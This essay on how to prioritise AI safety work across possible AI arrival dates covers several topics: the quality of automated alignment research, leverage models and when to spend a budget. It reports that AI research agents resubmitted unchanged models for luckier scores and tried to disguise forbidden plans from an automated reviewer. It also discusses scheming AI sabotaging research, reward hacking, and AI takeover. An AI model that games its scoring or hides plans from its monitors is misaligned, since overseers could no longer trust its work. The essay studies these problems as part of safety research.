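The argument works only if AI systems become able to do this kind of research while there is still time to use the results, and if somebody assigns them to it and pays for the computing power. The human head start must also make a difference, which it might not if the AI could have reached the same point quickly without it. Finally, people must be able to tell whether the results are right.

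In the worked example, the argument does not have to succeed often. Let r be the share of its value that B's research keeps when AI arrives before it is finished. B's expected good is then

0.04 × (0.2 + 0.8r)

and B overtakes A once r is above about 5 per cent. Suppose the research keeps its full value if a list of conditions all hold, and nothing otherwise. With four conditions that each have an even chance, r is about 6 per cent and B wins. With five, it is about 3 per cent and A wins. Somebody who accepts the general idea could reasonably come down on either side.

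One critic commenting on the post guessed that short timelines make long-range research a tenth as useful. If that means r is 10 per cent, B still wins. But he also worried that flawed theories could do harm by steering AI researchers in the wrong direction, which could make r negative. He suspected motivated reasoning too, because people who already do theoretical work can take the argument as reassurance that they need not change course. That is a reason to examine the premises carefully, but it doesn't make any of them false.

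Others disagreed about who would give the AI its instructions. If AI companies control the best systems, researchers may need to convince the companies' leaders that a topic is worth the computing power. An optimist replied that several companies have models of similar strength, so researchers would still have access to a strong model if only one company kept selling it. A sceptic answered that companies might withdraw their best models once these became useful for cyberwarfare or worth more in-house than on the market. If progress were also accelerating, a public model 90 days behind the best private one could be far less capable.

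### Whether people could check the results

The bluntest objection in that discussion was that the AI doing the research would be misaligned. A *scheming* AI, meaning one that covertly pursues a hidden goal, could sabotage the work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a programme in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. They argue that this plan could fail even without sabotage.

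Some tasks are *crisp*, such as proving a theorem, while others are *fuzzy* and have no clear standard of success. People judge some fuzzy tasks well. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they cannot define one precisely. The danger is in fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much stronger one. If people train an AI on their own approval of such work, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones they fail to notice.

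Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because they could discover them only by releasing a dangerous system.

Combining the evidence is also a problem. Suppose ten AI-written papers each double the odds that a new model is safe. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 1,000. If all ten depend on the same assumption, the multiplier could be as low as two. Copies of the same AI are likely to share assumptions because they have the same training, and they can produce papers much faster than people can check them for shared assumptions.

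Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI systems for this work, and both have serious gaps. Researchers could train the AI on similar tasks that are easier to check, but they would need to know that its skill carries over to the real task, which is hard to measure when nobody can grade that task. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier parts, which is called *scalable oversight*, but existing versions have no good method for combining the parts when the evidence is correlated.

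This is a problem for the handover argument, which is most attractive for theoretical work. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can confirm that a theorem about ideal agents follows from its axioms, but people are bad at judging fuzzy questions, such as whether the theorem is useful for understanding a real AI system.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Two studies published in the summer of 2026 used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a researcher, with very different results. The model did well when a benchmark could score each attempt and badly when the question was open-ended.

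In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) at Anthropic gave AI agents ten known alignment failures to fix in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, starting from a shared survey of the literature. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. It could also read the other agents' results. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

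The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. The best method for each of the ten failures also improved the score on the hidden benchmark.

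For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding graphics processors, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The agents could test a method and improve it, while each human idea got a single trial. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is because some high scores are luck. In its summary, Anthropic says the agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap and human researchers 20 per cent. The human figure appears to be an average, since the best human idea that left the model's abilities intact closed more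 than half the gap. The study is good evidence that agents can search quickly and cheaply through methods for a measurable problem, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people.

It also offers a partial test of the human head start. The team ran the agents 30 times with a researcher's idea as the starting point and 30 times without one, and the two groups did about equally well. But the agents in both groups had read the published literature, so the experiment did not show that human ideas were useless. On sycophancy, with a single run per condition, the agents closed 29 per cent of the gap with the literature review and about 21 per cent without it. Still, 98 per cent of the methods they proposed for sycophancy followed an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. The agents appear to have relied heavily on earlier human research and gained little from one more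 suggestion.

Monitoring flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the team notes that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. It closed 65 per cent of the safety gap on an automated audit, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so the two versions could differ greatly in ways it did not measure. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reported that agents outperformed people,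 in this case at working out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 two research questions with no score to optimize. These were the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus graphics processors and the open web. The papers' authors then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

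The human experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done almost all the engineering itself, including hundreds of experiments, and its first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But it dropped its most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In the personas project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, and never started again with a new approach. It left more than half of its model budget unspent in both projects.

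The team repeated the data-change project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, to check whether their setup had caused the earlier mistakes. The model found a better dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It spent the whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on early ideas, which left little for testing the one it chose.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway fashion. The grades were so low that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, but it could have affected the diagnosis of what went wrong. A dozen colleagues surveyed beforehand gave a median 30 per cent chance of at least a weak acceptance. Most also expected the agent to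 get stuck on technical errors, which it did not.

OpenAI's experience falls between the two studies. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities.

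The company made all these measurements itself, using an AI classifier to judge success and excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. An intern in this sense could extend a theory of agents if someone divided the work into well-defined pieces. But dividing up the work is a large part of theoretical research, so the announcement supports only a limited version of the handover argument.

These results may already understate what AI can do. By November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. But outsiders cannot always use the strongest systems for research. In the summer, Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research. The team was trying to arrange an exception. The forum post's critics had predicted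 this kind of restricted access.

AI that can finish the research and AI that makes it urgent may also arrive close together. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic's amended share prospectus warned that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028 and admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to aligned AI that improves itself without human help. Tools that automate safety research also speed up work on capabilities, where results are usually easier to measure. Chen and colleagues say that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some serious failures may appear only after a model has worked for days.

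### Which gaps this changes

Finding training fixes for failures that already have good benchmarks is the work that has most clearly become less urgent for people, because agents can do it cheaply. Anthropic's team has released its code, so outsiders can run the process too. Extra human effort on such a gap now mostly brings the result forward, as a donation does when other donors are about to fund the same work. Engineering-heavy experiments can often wait for the same reason, unless their results would change what people do in the meantime. Someone still has to supervise the agents and confirm that a better score reflects better behaviour.

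Building the benchmarks has become more urgent. Agents have no target to optimise when nobody can measure a failure, and the most dangerous failures may be new or too rare to have appeared in weaker models. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research into what alignment should aim for and how to measure it, and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. He expects AI to take over empirical experiments most readily. Benchmark design usually happens alongside those experiments, but he groups it with conceptual research because it depends on similar judgement and may be much harder to automate.

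Methods for checking AI-written research also deserve more human effort, since every handover depends on them. Researchers can start with questions whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking AI to continue projects that are already finished but that it has never seen, and having non-experts judge work that experts can grade. They also propose a contest in which one team uses an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. All of this can start with current models, and the results would show which kinds of research are safe to hand over.

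Theoretical research that takes a long time to become useful gains less than the forum post suggests. The post's main premise held in 2026 for problems whose solutions can be scored, but theoretical problems rarely allow this. The evidence favours getting a theory into a form that others can use, even if this takes some time away from finishing it. A researcher one year into a six-year project could publish a statement of the problem, a test that any solution would have to pass and an account of the approaches that failed. Anthropic's agents built on what they found in the literature and could not have used ideas that existed only in a researcher's private notes.

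## Whether to favour early-arrival scenarios beyond their probability

How much good a finished project does often depends on when AI arrives, but multiplying the project's value by its chance of finishing in time ignores this. A safety technique ready in 2027 might be one of a handful if AI arrives that year, and one of hundreds if it arrives in 2045.

*Leverage* is the good an action would be expected to do if AI arrived at a particular time, leaving aside how likely that time is. A donor who wants the overall expected good has to combine the two:

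expected good = sum over arrival dates of (probability of the date × leverage on that date)

Suppose one project would do 3 units of good if AI arrived in 2027 and none otherwise, and another would do 1 unit if AI arrived in 2035 and none otherwise. A donor who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and 2035 a 40 per cent chance should expect 0.6 units from the first project and 0.4 from the second. The first project is the better choice even though 2035 is twice as likely. People who favour early-arrival scenarios beyond their probability are claiming that a given amount of work does more good in those scenarios.

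In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney points out that the likelihood of different AI arrival dates has received far more attention than how much anyone could achieve in each case. He lists four reasons to act on shorter timelines and five to act on longer ones. He finds the reasons for shorter timelines a bit stronger, and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile of one's own forecast, the date by which AI has a 30 per cent chance of having arrived. In the forecast Kokotajlo made in March 2026, that date was early 2029, about a year before his median.

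### Reasons to give early arrival more weight

If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them will have done a larger share of the work. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a model. He compared AI arriving "soon", which then meant within 20 years, with AI arriving in the five decades after that. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to one divided by all the work people will have done by the deadline. The comparison then needs three ratios, which he multiplied together:

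value of work on soon ÷ value of work on later =
(chance of soon ÷ chance of later)
× (usefulness of today's work for soon ÷ its usefulness for later)
× (total work by the later deadline ÷ total work by the soon deadline)

He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, including one for a fourth ratio that he needed for a second model.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
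|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI soon ÷ chance of AI later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Usefulness of today's work, soon ÷ later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians of the first three gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought that scenario much less likely. Without the 0.22 for relative probability, the early scenario had 15 times the leverage.

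The first model assumes that today's work doesn't affect how much others do later. The second assumes that work attracts more work and that both fields grow exponentially. If someone adds 1 per cent to all the work ever done on a problem, the total at the deadline will be 1 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, whenever the deadline comes. The value of the addition therefore depends on the amount of past work and not on the time available. Using the medians, work on the earlier scenario was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on the later one.

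Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and took them as only weak support for more work on early arrival. He also warned that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's could reverse the answer. In the first model, someone who gave all the lowest estimates would get a ratio of 0.12, and someone who gave all the highest would get 153. Opinions about the probabilities have changed greatly since 2015, but his two models still describe the main disagreement, over whether present work mostly does good directly or mostly brings in more work.

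Early arrival is also easier to plan for. If AI arrives in 2028, the leading companies, the technology and the US president will probably be the same as today's. Toby Ord writes that by 2035, today's leading AI companies might have gone bankrupt when an investment bubble burst, export controls might have pushed China into building its own chip industry, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI regulation. Nine years before he wrote, nobody had built a large language model. Plans that rely on the details of 2026 could be useless by 2035.

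Safety researchers may also lose influence over time. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor note that many of these researchers now work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them. A method researchers develop this year has a good chance of reaching the people who would use it. They would have less access to those people if a government took over development or China moved ahead.

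The risk is probably higher if AI arrives early. Forethought expects a faster *takeoff*, the climb from automated AI research to AI far beyond human ability, which would give institutions less time to react. It would also weaken safety methods that use an older, trusted model to watch a newer one, because the gap between the two would be wider. Early arrival could lower the risk in one way, because current models learn a good deal about human values from human writing and a later kind of AI might not.

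Safety work has more to prevent when the risk is higher. Delaney calls this "firefighting", and it matters most to people who are fairly optimistic overall. Suppose someone gives early arrival a 25 per cent chance and later arrival a 75 per cent chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 per cent if arrival is early and 5 per cent if it is later. Early arrival then accounts for two thirds of the total risk.

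People who prepare for early arrival can change their plans if it doesn't happen, but those who prepare for 2040 and find in 2027 that they have six months left can't recover the lost time.

### Reasons to give later arrival more weight

The argument about changing plans applies only to work that people can safely put off. Forethought and Delaney both point out that some work for long timelines has to start now. A movement that takes 15 years to grow will not be ready for 2041 if it starts in 2031, and some international agreements may need many steps in sequence.

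Resources also grow. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which supplies many of AI safety's donors and researchers, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Many people in the field are still early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to ask people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone. However, he chose a successful example, and most new organisations don't grow like that.

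Donors may also have better things to fund later. A slower takeoff could leave years in which AI systems do the work of human researchers but remain under control. Donors could then pay for as much safety research as they could afford, without finding and training people. But this depends on being able to check AI-written research, and other funders would have the same opportunity.

Delaney adds a political reason. Someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to calls for AI regulation may expect a later government to be more receptive. People also learn more about the problem as time passes. Forethought notes that researchers have publicly analysed some major dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, only in the last few years.

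### When early arrival looks hopeless

Very pessimistic people have a special reason to prepare for AGI arriving later. The title of the forum post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* is cut short in some copies.

One argument is that no current idea would reliably align an AGI and that everyone will die if one arrives within five years, so people who can't help on that schedule should work on things that would help in 20 or 50 years.

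The reasoning depends on how preparation affects the chance of success. Suppose each piece of work multiplies the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 1.1, whatever the initial odds. It then changes the probability most when that probability starts near 50 per cent, and hardly at all when it starts near zero or 100 per cent. Plotted against the amount of work done, the probability follows an S-shaped *logistic curve*.

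| | Chance of success if AI arrives early | Gain from the work | Chance of success if AI arrives late | Gain from the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 1% | 0.1 points | 40% | 2.3 points |
| Optimist | 80% | 1.5 points | 95% | 0.4 points |

The pessimist has about 23 times as much leverage if AI arrives late as if it arrives early, while the optimist has more than three times as much if it arrives early. They can therefore make opposite plans even if they agree about when AI will arrive and how useful the work is.

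Delaney calls the pessimist's strategy "playing to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that could still win a losing hand. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* warns against staking everything on one unlikely scheme, and recommends spending much of the time looking for new outs, including policies that would give researchers more time. Such a pessimist can try to delay AI and also prepare for a world in which it happens to come late.

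The pessimist still has to weigh the late scenario by its probability. If late arrival is only 30 per cent likely, its advantage falls from 23-fold to about tenfold. Allowing for overconfidence reduces the advantage even more. Suppose the pessimist admits a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about early arrival, and that the true chance of success would then be 50 per cent. The expected gain from early work more than triples, which cuts the 23-fold advantage to sevenfold. The argument for giving up on early arrival is therefore strong only for people who are almost certain it would end in disaster.

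### The value of a future without AI takeover

MacAskill and Taylor point out that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows would be a good one, and that how good it would be may depend on when AI arrives. Most discussions of leverage leave this out.

They separate two kinds of impact. *Takeover impact* comes from making an AI takeover less likely, and *trajectory impact* comes from making the future better if no takeover happens:

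takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that value × probability of avoiding a takeover

A footnote in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* combines them. Let P be the probability of avoiding a takeover and K the value of the future if that happens, on a scale where a takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. If someone's work raises P from P₁ to P₂ and K from K₁ to K₂, the total gain is

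(P₂ − P₁) × K₁ + P₂ × (K₂ − K₁)

If K is 0.27, for example, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.0027. If P is 0.8, raising K by 0.01 is worth 0.008. The lower someone's estimate of K, the less value they should expect from preventing a takeover alone.

The two authors compare three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, they expect a leading US company to do it, in a world much like today's, with no binding international agreements. By 2035, China might be ahead and AI would have had a decade to spread through the economy. By 2045, China and the US would be about equally likely to lead, and takeoff would probably be slower.

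They then estimate K by assuming that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that civilisation must pass five tests to reach one. First, it must prevent fewer than 20 people from controlling almost all the world's resources. Second, it must avoid other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and war between great powers. Third, enough people with good starting values must have power. Fourth, those people must avoid corrupting their values or fixing them too early, and must strike bargains with people who want other things. The fifth test is whether a near-best future follows if the other four are passed. The authors set that chance to 1 for every date because they had no strong view on how it varies.

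| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
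| Near-best future after all that | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

For 2027, Taylor gives the US an 85 per cent chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country, and a 22 per cent chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10 per cent chance of such a lead, with a 50 per cent chance of extreme concentration of power if it gains one. Together these make a risk of about 24 per cent, which leaves the 76 per cent in her first row. For 2035, she lowers the risk of a US coup to 10 per cent but raises China's chance of a decisive lead to 30 per cent. For 2045, she puts China's chance at 50 per cent, which is the main reason the figures in the row fall again.

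On Taylor's figures, a future without a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as it is if AI arrives in 2027 (0.27 ÷ 0.21). On MacAskill's, it is worth about 1.54 times as much (0.068 ÷ 0.044). Work on the 2027 scenario therefore has higher leverage only if someone could reduce takeover risk by more than 1.29 or 1.54 percentage points there for every point they could reduce it in the 2035 scenario. Without rounding the published products, the thresholds are 1.31 and 1.56.

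Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14, so her advantage for 2035 over 2045 is 1.75-fold, not 1.93-fold. Correcting a slight error in MacAskill's 2045 figure raises his advantage from 1.58-fold to 1.62-fold. Neither correction changes the order of the dates or the comparison with 2027.

The thresholds also leave out probability, so someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 would have to double them. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 could have good reason to prepare for that year even if they would have less leverage then.

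### How far to trust the model

Forethought published the work as a rough research note, and its authors describe several rows as guesses whose reasoning they can't spell out. Before the exercise, they expected the future to be more valuable on longer timelines, because short ones seemed chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much more influence China might have later. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They think the numbers matter less than the general point that the calculation should include the value of the future.

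MacAskill and Taylor disagree by a factor of nearly five about how good the future would be if AI arrived in 2027, mostly because MacAskill thinks it much less likely than Taylor does that people with good enough values would hold power. The disagreement mostly cancels out when each of them compares one arrival date with another. Both rank 2035 first, but their agreement is weak evidence because they wrote the note together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments behind his estimates.

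The advantage of 2035 over 2027 depends heavily on the assumption that only near-best futures count. The note attributes the lower value of short timelines mainly to extreme concentration of power, but the row for that factor alone makes 2035 only 5 per cent better than 2027 on Taylor's numbers and 8 per cent better on MacAskill's. The rows about values and reflection contribute more, although milder concentration of power affects those too. Someone who thinks an ordinary free and peaceful future would be worth most of what the best future would be could drop both of those rows. The advantage of 2035 then shrinks to about 4 per cent on Taylor's numbers and 6 per cent on MacAskill's.

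Even the original thresholds are low compared with the possible effect of neglectedness. Between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035, a field growing by 10 per cent a year would become about 2.1 times as large, and one growing by 25 per cent about 6 times as large. With logarithmic returns, a researcher's direct work would therefore reduce takeover risk 2 to 6 times as much in the early scenario as in the later one, which is well above 1.56. If returns followed a square root, as they may in young fields, the range would be about 1.5 to 2.4, and the low end would fall between the two authors' thresholds.

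This advantage disappears for resources that grow as fast as the field. A donor who invests money at the field's growth rate can pay for the same share of the work in 2035 as in 2027, so the greater value of the 2035 future favours saving for 2035. This assumes that the field grows steadily and that the donor can spend the money equally well at both dates. Forethought expects donors to have trouble spending tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, which strengthens the case for the later date. Its own, less formal reasoning leads to the same division. It thinks experienced people who can start direct work now should focus on the shorter timelines, and funders on dates closer to 2035.

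For trajectory impact, they tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios in which AI arrives in 2045. They think civilisation is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives later, so an improvement to the future is more likely to matter. They don't know whether such improvements become easier or harder to make. People will understand the problems better by then, but today's safety community may have little influence over whoever is building the AI.

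### Hedging against early arrival and betting on it

Ord wants the world to hedge against AI arriving early by giving that scenario somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least prepared. In *Broad Timelines*, he urges governments, academics and civil society to hedge much more. He is less sure about people who already work on AI risk. He thinks they are hedging strongly and may have gone further by betting that AI will come early.

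Favouring early-arrival scenarios has drawbacks if AI comes late. Nobody will have founded the research fields and institutions that take a decade to build. The public may also stop believing people who spent years warning about a danger that hasn't appeared. One reader of Ord's post added that AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward. Another replied that the companies would do so anyway.

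The most prominent reply to Ord came from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He agrees that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He gives about a 25 per cent chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. He also thinks work on short timelines has more leverage because it is more neglected, the risk is greater and people think more clearly about concrete, near-term problems.

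Ord's and Greenblatt's forecasts differ less in practice than they appear to. A five-year project such as Ord's book keeps about 80 per cent of its value on his forecast and about 50 per cent on Greenblatt's. Some of this 1.6-fold difference exists only because AI research could be fully automated before AI transforms the world. In an interview by Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord accepts that a long project might lose as much as half its value in this way, but says that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for it.

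A larger factual disagreement is about how well work transfers between scenarios. Greenblatt expects most work for short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, and work for long timelines to be less useful if AI comes early. Suppose early arrival has a 25 per cent chance, and work aimed at it does 1 unit of good if AI arrives early and 0.6 units if it arrives late. Suppose also that work aimed at late arrival does 1 unit if AI arrives late and 0.1 if it arrives early. The expected totals are 0.70 for work aimed at early arrival and 0.775 for work aimed at late arrival, which is slightly better. If good done in the early scenario is worth twice as much, the totals become 0.95 and 0.80, and work aimed at early arrival is better.

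Work on today's AI models probably does transfer in this way, since it trains researchers who can move on to other problems. But Ord's strongest examples are research fields and international institutions, and if nobody founds these in 2026, good experiments in the meantime won't bring them into existence by 2036. Greenblatt's view has room for some of this, as he has elsewhere called for more spending on building the community of people who care about the long-term future.

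They may also disagree about values. The counterargument Greenblatt takes most seriously is that a large share of effort should go towards making the future better, beyond preventing a takeover, and that this work has more leverage on long timelines. He currently rejects both claims but is very uncertain. Whether the work has more leverage on long timelines is a question of fact, but how much effort it deserves depends partly on how much better the best futures would be than an ordinary good one, which forecasts of AI progress cannot settle.

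Nobody seems to have measured how much current effort goes towards each possible arrival date. Ord says he doesn't know, and Delaney suggests that someone should find out. A reader of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of MacAskill and Taylor's note, had the impression that the community neglects medium and long timelines. A reader of Ord's post disagreed, saying that research on problems other than alignment usually assumes there will be plenty of time. Extra effort should go wherever there is too little now, so Ord and Greenblatt could each be right about leverage and still give the wrong advice if they have misjudged what other people are doing.

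A shared forecast can create gaps even if it is correct. The forum post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* describes funders who all think AI will probably arrive within ten years. Each pays for the same few top-ranked projects, and a project that needs 30 years gets nothing. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects, and funders conclude that there are no good ones. Funders could avoid this by checking what others have funded before they choose.

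### Which date each person should prepare for

Ord and Delaney both recommend that people specialise. The community needs to prepare for every plausible arrival date, but one person who tries to do so may prepare well for none of them. Two people with the same forecast can reasonably prepare for different dates, because their skills and opportunities differ.

A reader of Delaney's essay suggested a table of specific actions and the timelines on which each has the most leverage. The judgements in Delaney's essay and in MacAskill and Taylor's note are enough to draw up a rough version.

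| Work | Timelines with the most leverage | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Policy work inside AI companies | Very short | Delaney |
| Detailed safety plans using existing techniques | Short | Forethought |
| Direct work against takeover by experienced people | Short | Forethought |
| US government policy | Nearly all | Delaney |
| Funding work against takeover | Medium, around 2035 | Forethought |
| Policy work in China and in middle powers | Medium and long | Delaney |
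| Support for candidates for junior political office | Medium and long | Forethought |
| Outreach to school and university students | Medium and long | Forethought |
| Improving a future without takeover | Long, around 2045 | Forethought |

People who already work at AI companies or in important government posts have the clearest reason to prepare for early arrival. Few others could replace them within a year, and much of what they know about particular systems and colleagues will soon be out of date. By late 2026, the 2027 scenario was little more than a year away, so only work that produces results quickly could still affect it.

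Funders have more freedom because they can pay for several kinds of work at once. The argument for 2035 applies to money they can't spend well sooner. It is not a reason to turn down a strong project that is ready now, especially if its researchers could move on to later problems.

Students are in nearly the opposite position from experienced researchers. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI*, a post written in half an hour after a few hours' thought, raises the concern that newcomers who become convinced of short timelines drop everything to work on them before they have the skills to contribute much. A simple example supports this concern. Suppose a student could do 1 unit of work a year starting now, or train for three years and then do 5 units a year. If AI arrives in two years, starting now produces 2 units and training produces none. If AI arrives in ten years, starting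 now produces 10 units and training produces 35. Even if work is worth four times as much in the early scenario, the student should train unless the chance of early arrival is above about 76 per cent. The answer would change for a student who could learn just as quickly on the job, since they would not have to give up early work to train.

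## How fast to spend a limited budget

A funder who has chosen a gap still has to decide how much to spend on it this year. Saved money earns a return and can pay for more research later, but it may be useless if AI arrives before anyone spends it. Two published models of this choice give answers ranging from spending nothing for decades to spending 35 per cent of the budget every year.

### A budget for two periods

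Suppose a funder divides a budget between two periods. AI arrives at the end of the first period with probability p, and otherwise at the end of the second. Savings earn 10 per cent between the periods. The amount of research in each period is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. Money left over when AI arrives has no value.

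Call the spending in the two periods x₁ and x₂. Research from the first period is ready in time whatever happens. Research from the second is ready in time only if AI arrives late, which has probability 1 − p. The funder therefore maximises

expected research = x₁^0.3 + (1 − p) × x₂^0.3

At the best split, moving a dollar from one period to the other gains nothing. One more dollar in the first period adds 0.3 × x₁^(−0.7) of research. If the funder saves that dollar, it becomes $1.10 and adds an expected 1.1 × (1 − p) × 0.3 × x₂^(−0.7). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

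x₂ ÷ x₁ = [(1 − p) × 1.1]^(1/0.7)

If p is 0.2, the bracket is 0.88 and the ratio is 0.83. The funder spends 83 cents in the second period for every dollar in the first, and has to set aside 76 cents now to cover that. The first period therefore gets 1 ÷ 1.76 of the budget, or about 57 per cent. If p is 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.43 and the first period's share rises to about 72 per cent.

Even when the probability of early arrival, p, is 0.5, the funder saves more than a quarter of the budget for later, because the first dollars spent in any period achieve far more than the last. If returns barely diminished, with research growing as spending to the power 0.9, the funder would spend 80 per cent of the budget in the first period when p is 0.2 and nearly all of it when p is 0.5.

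Small errors in the split lose little research. A funder who plans for a p of 0.2 when the true figure is 0.5, or the reverse, loses about 1 per cent of the expected research, but spending the whole budget in the first period when p is 0.5 loses about 20 per cent.

### Money, research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a much fuller version of this calculation. It models a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder buys *research*, which includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers, and *influence*, which is the ability to affect how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or policy. The funder saves the rest.

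The model tracks the stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I). With Cook's own estimates filled in, they change each year as follows, where x_R and x_I are the amounts spent on research and influence:

change in money = r × M − x_R − x_I

change in research = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in influence = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

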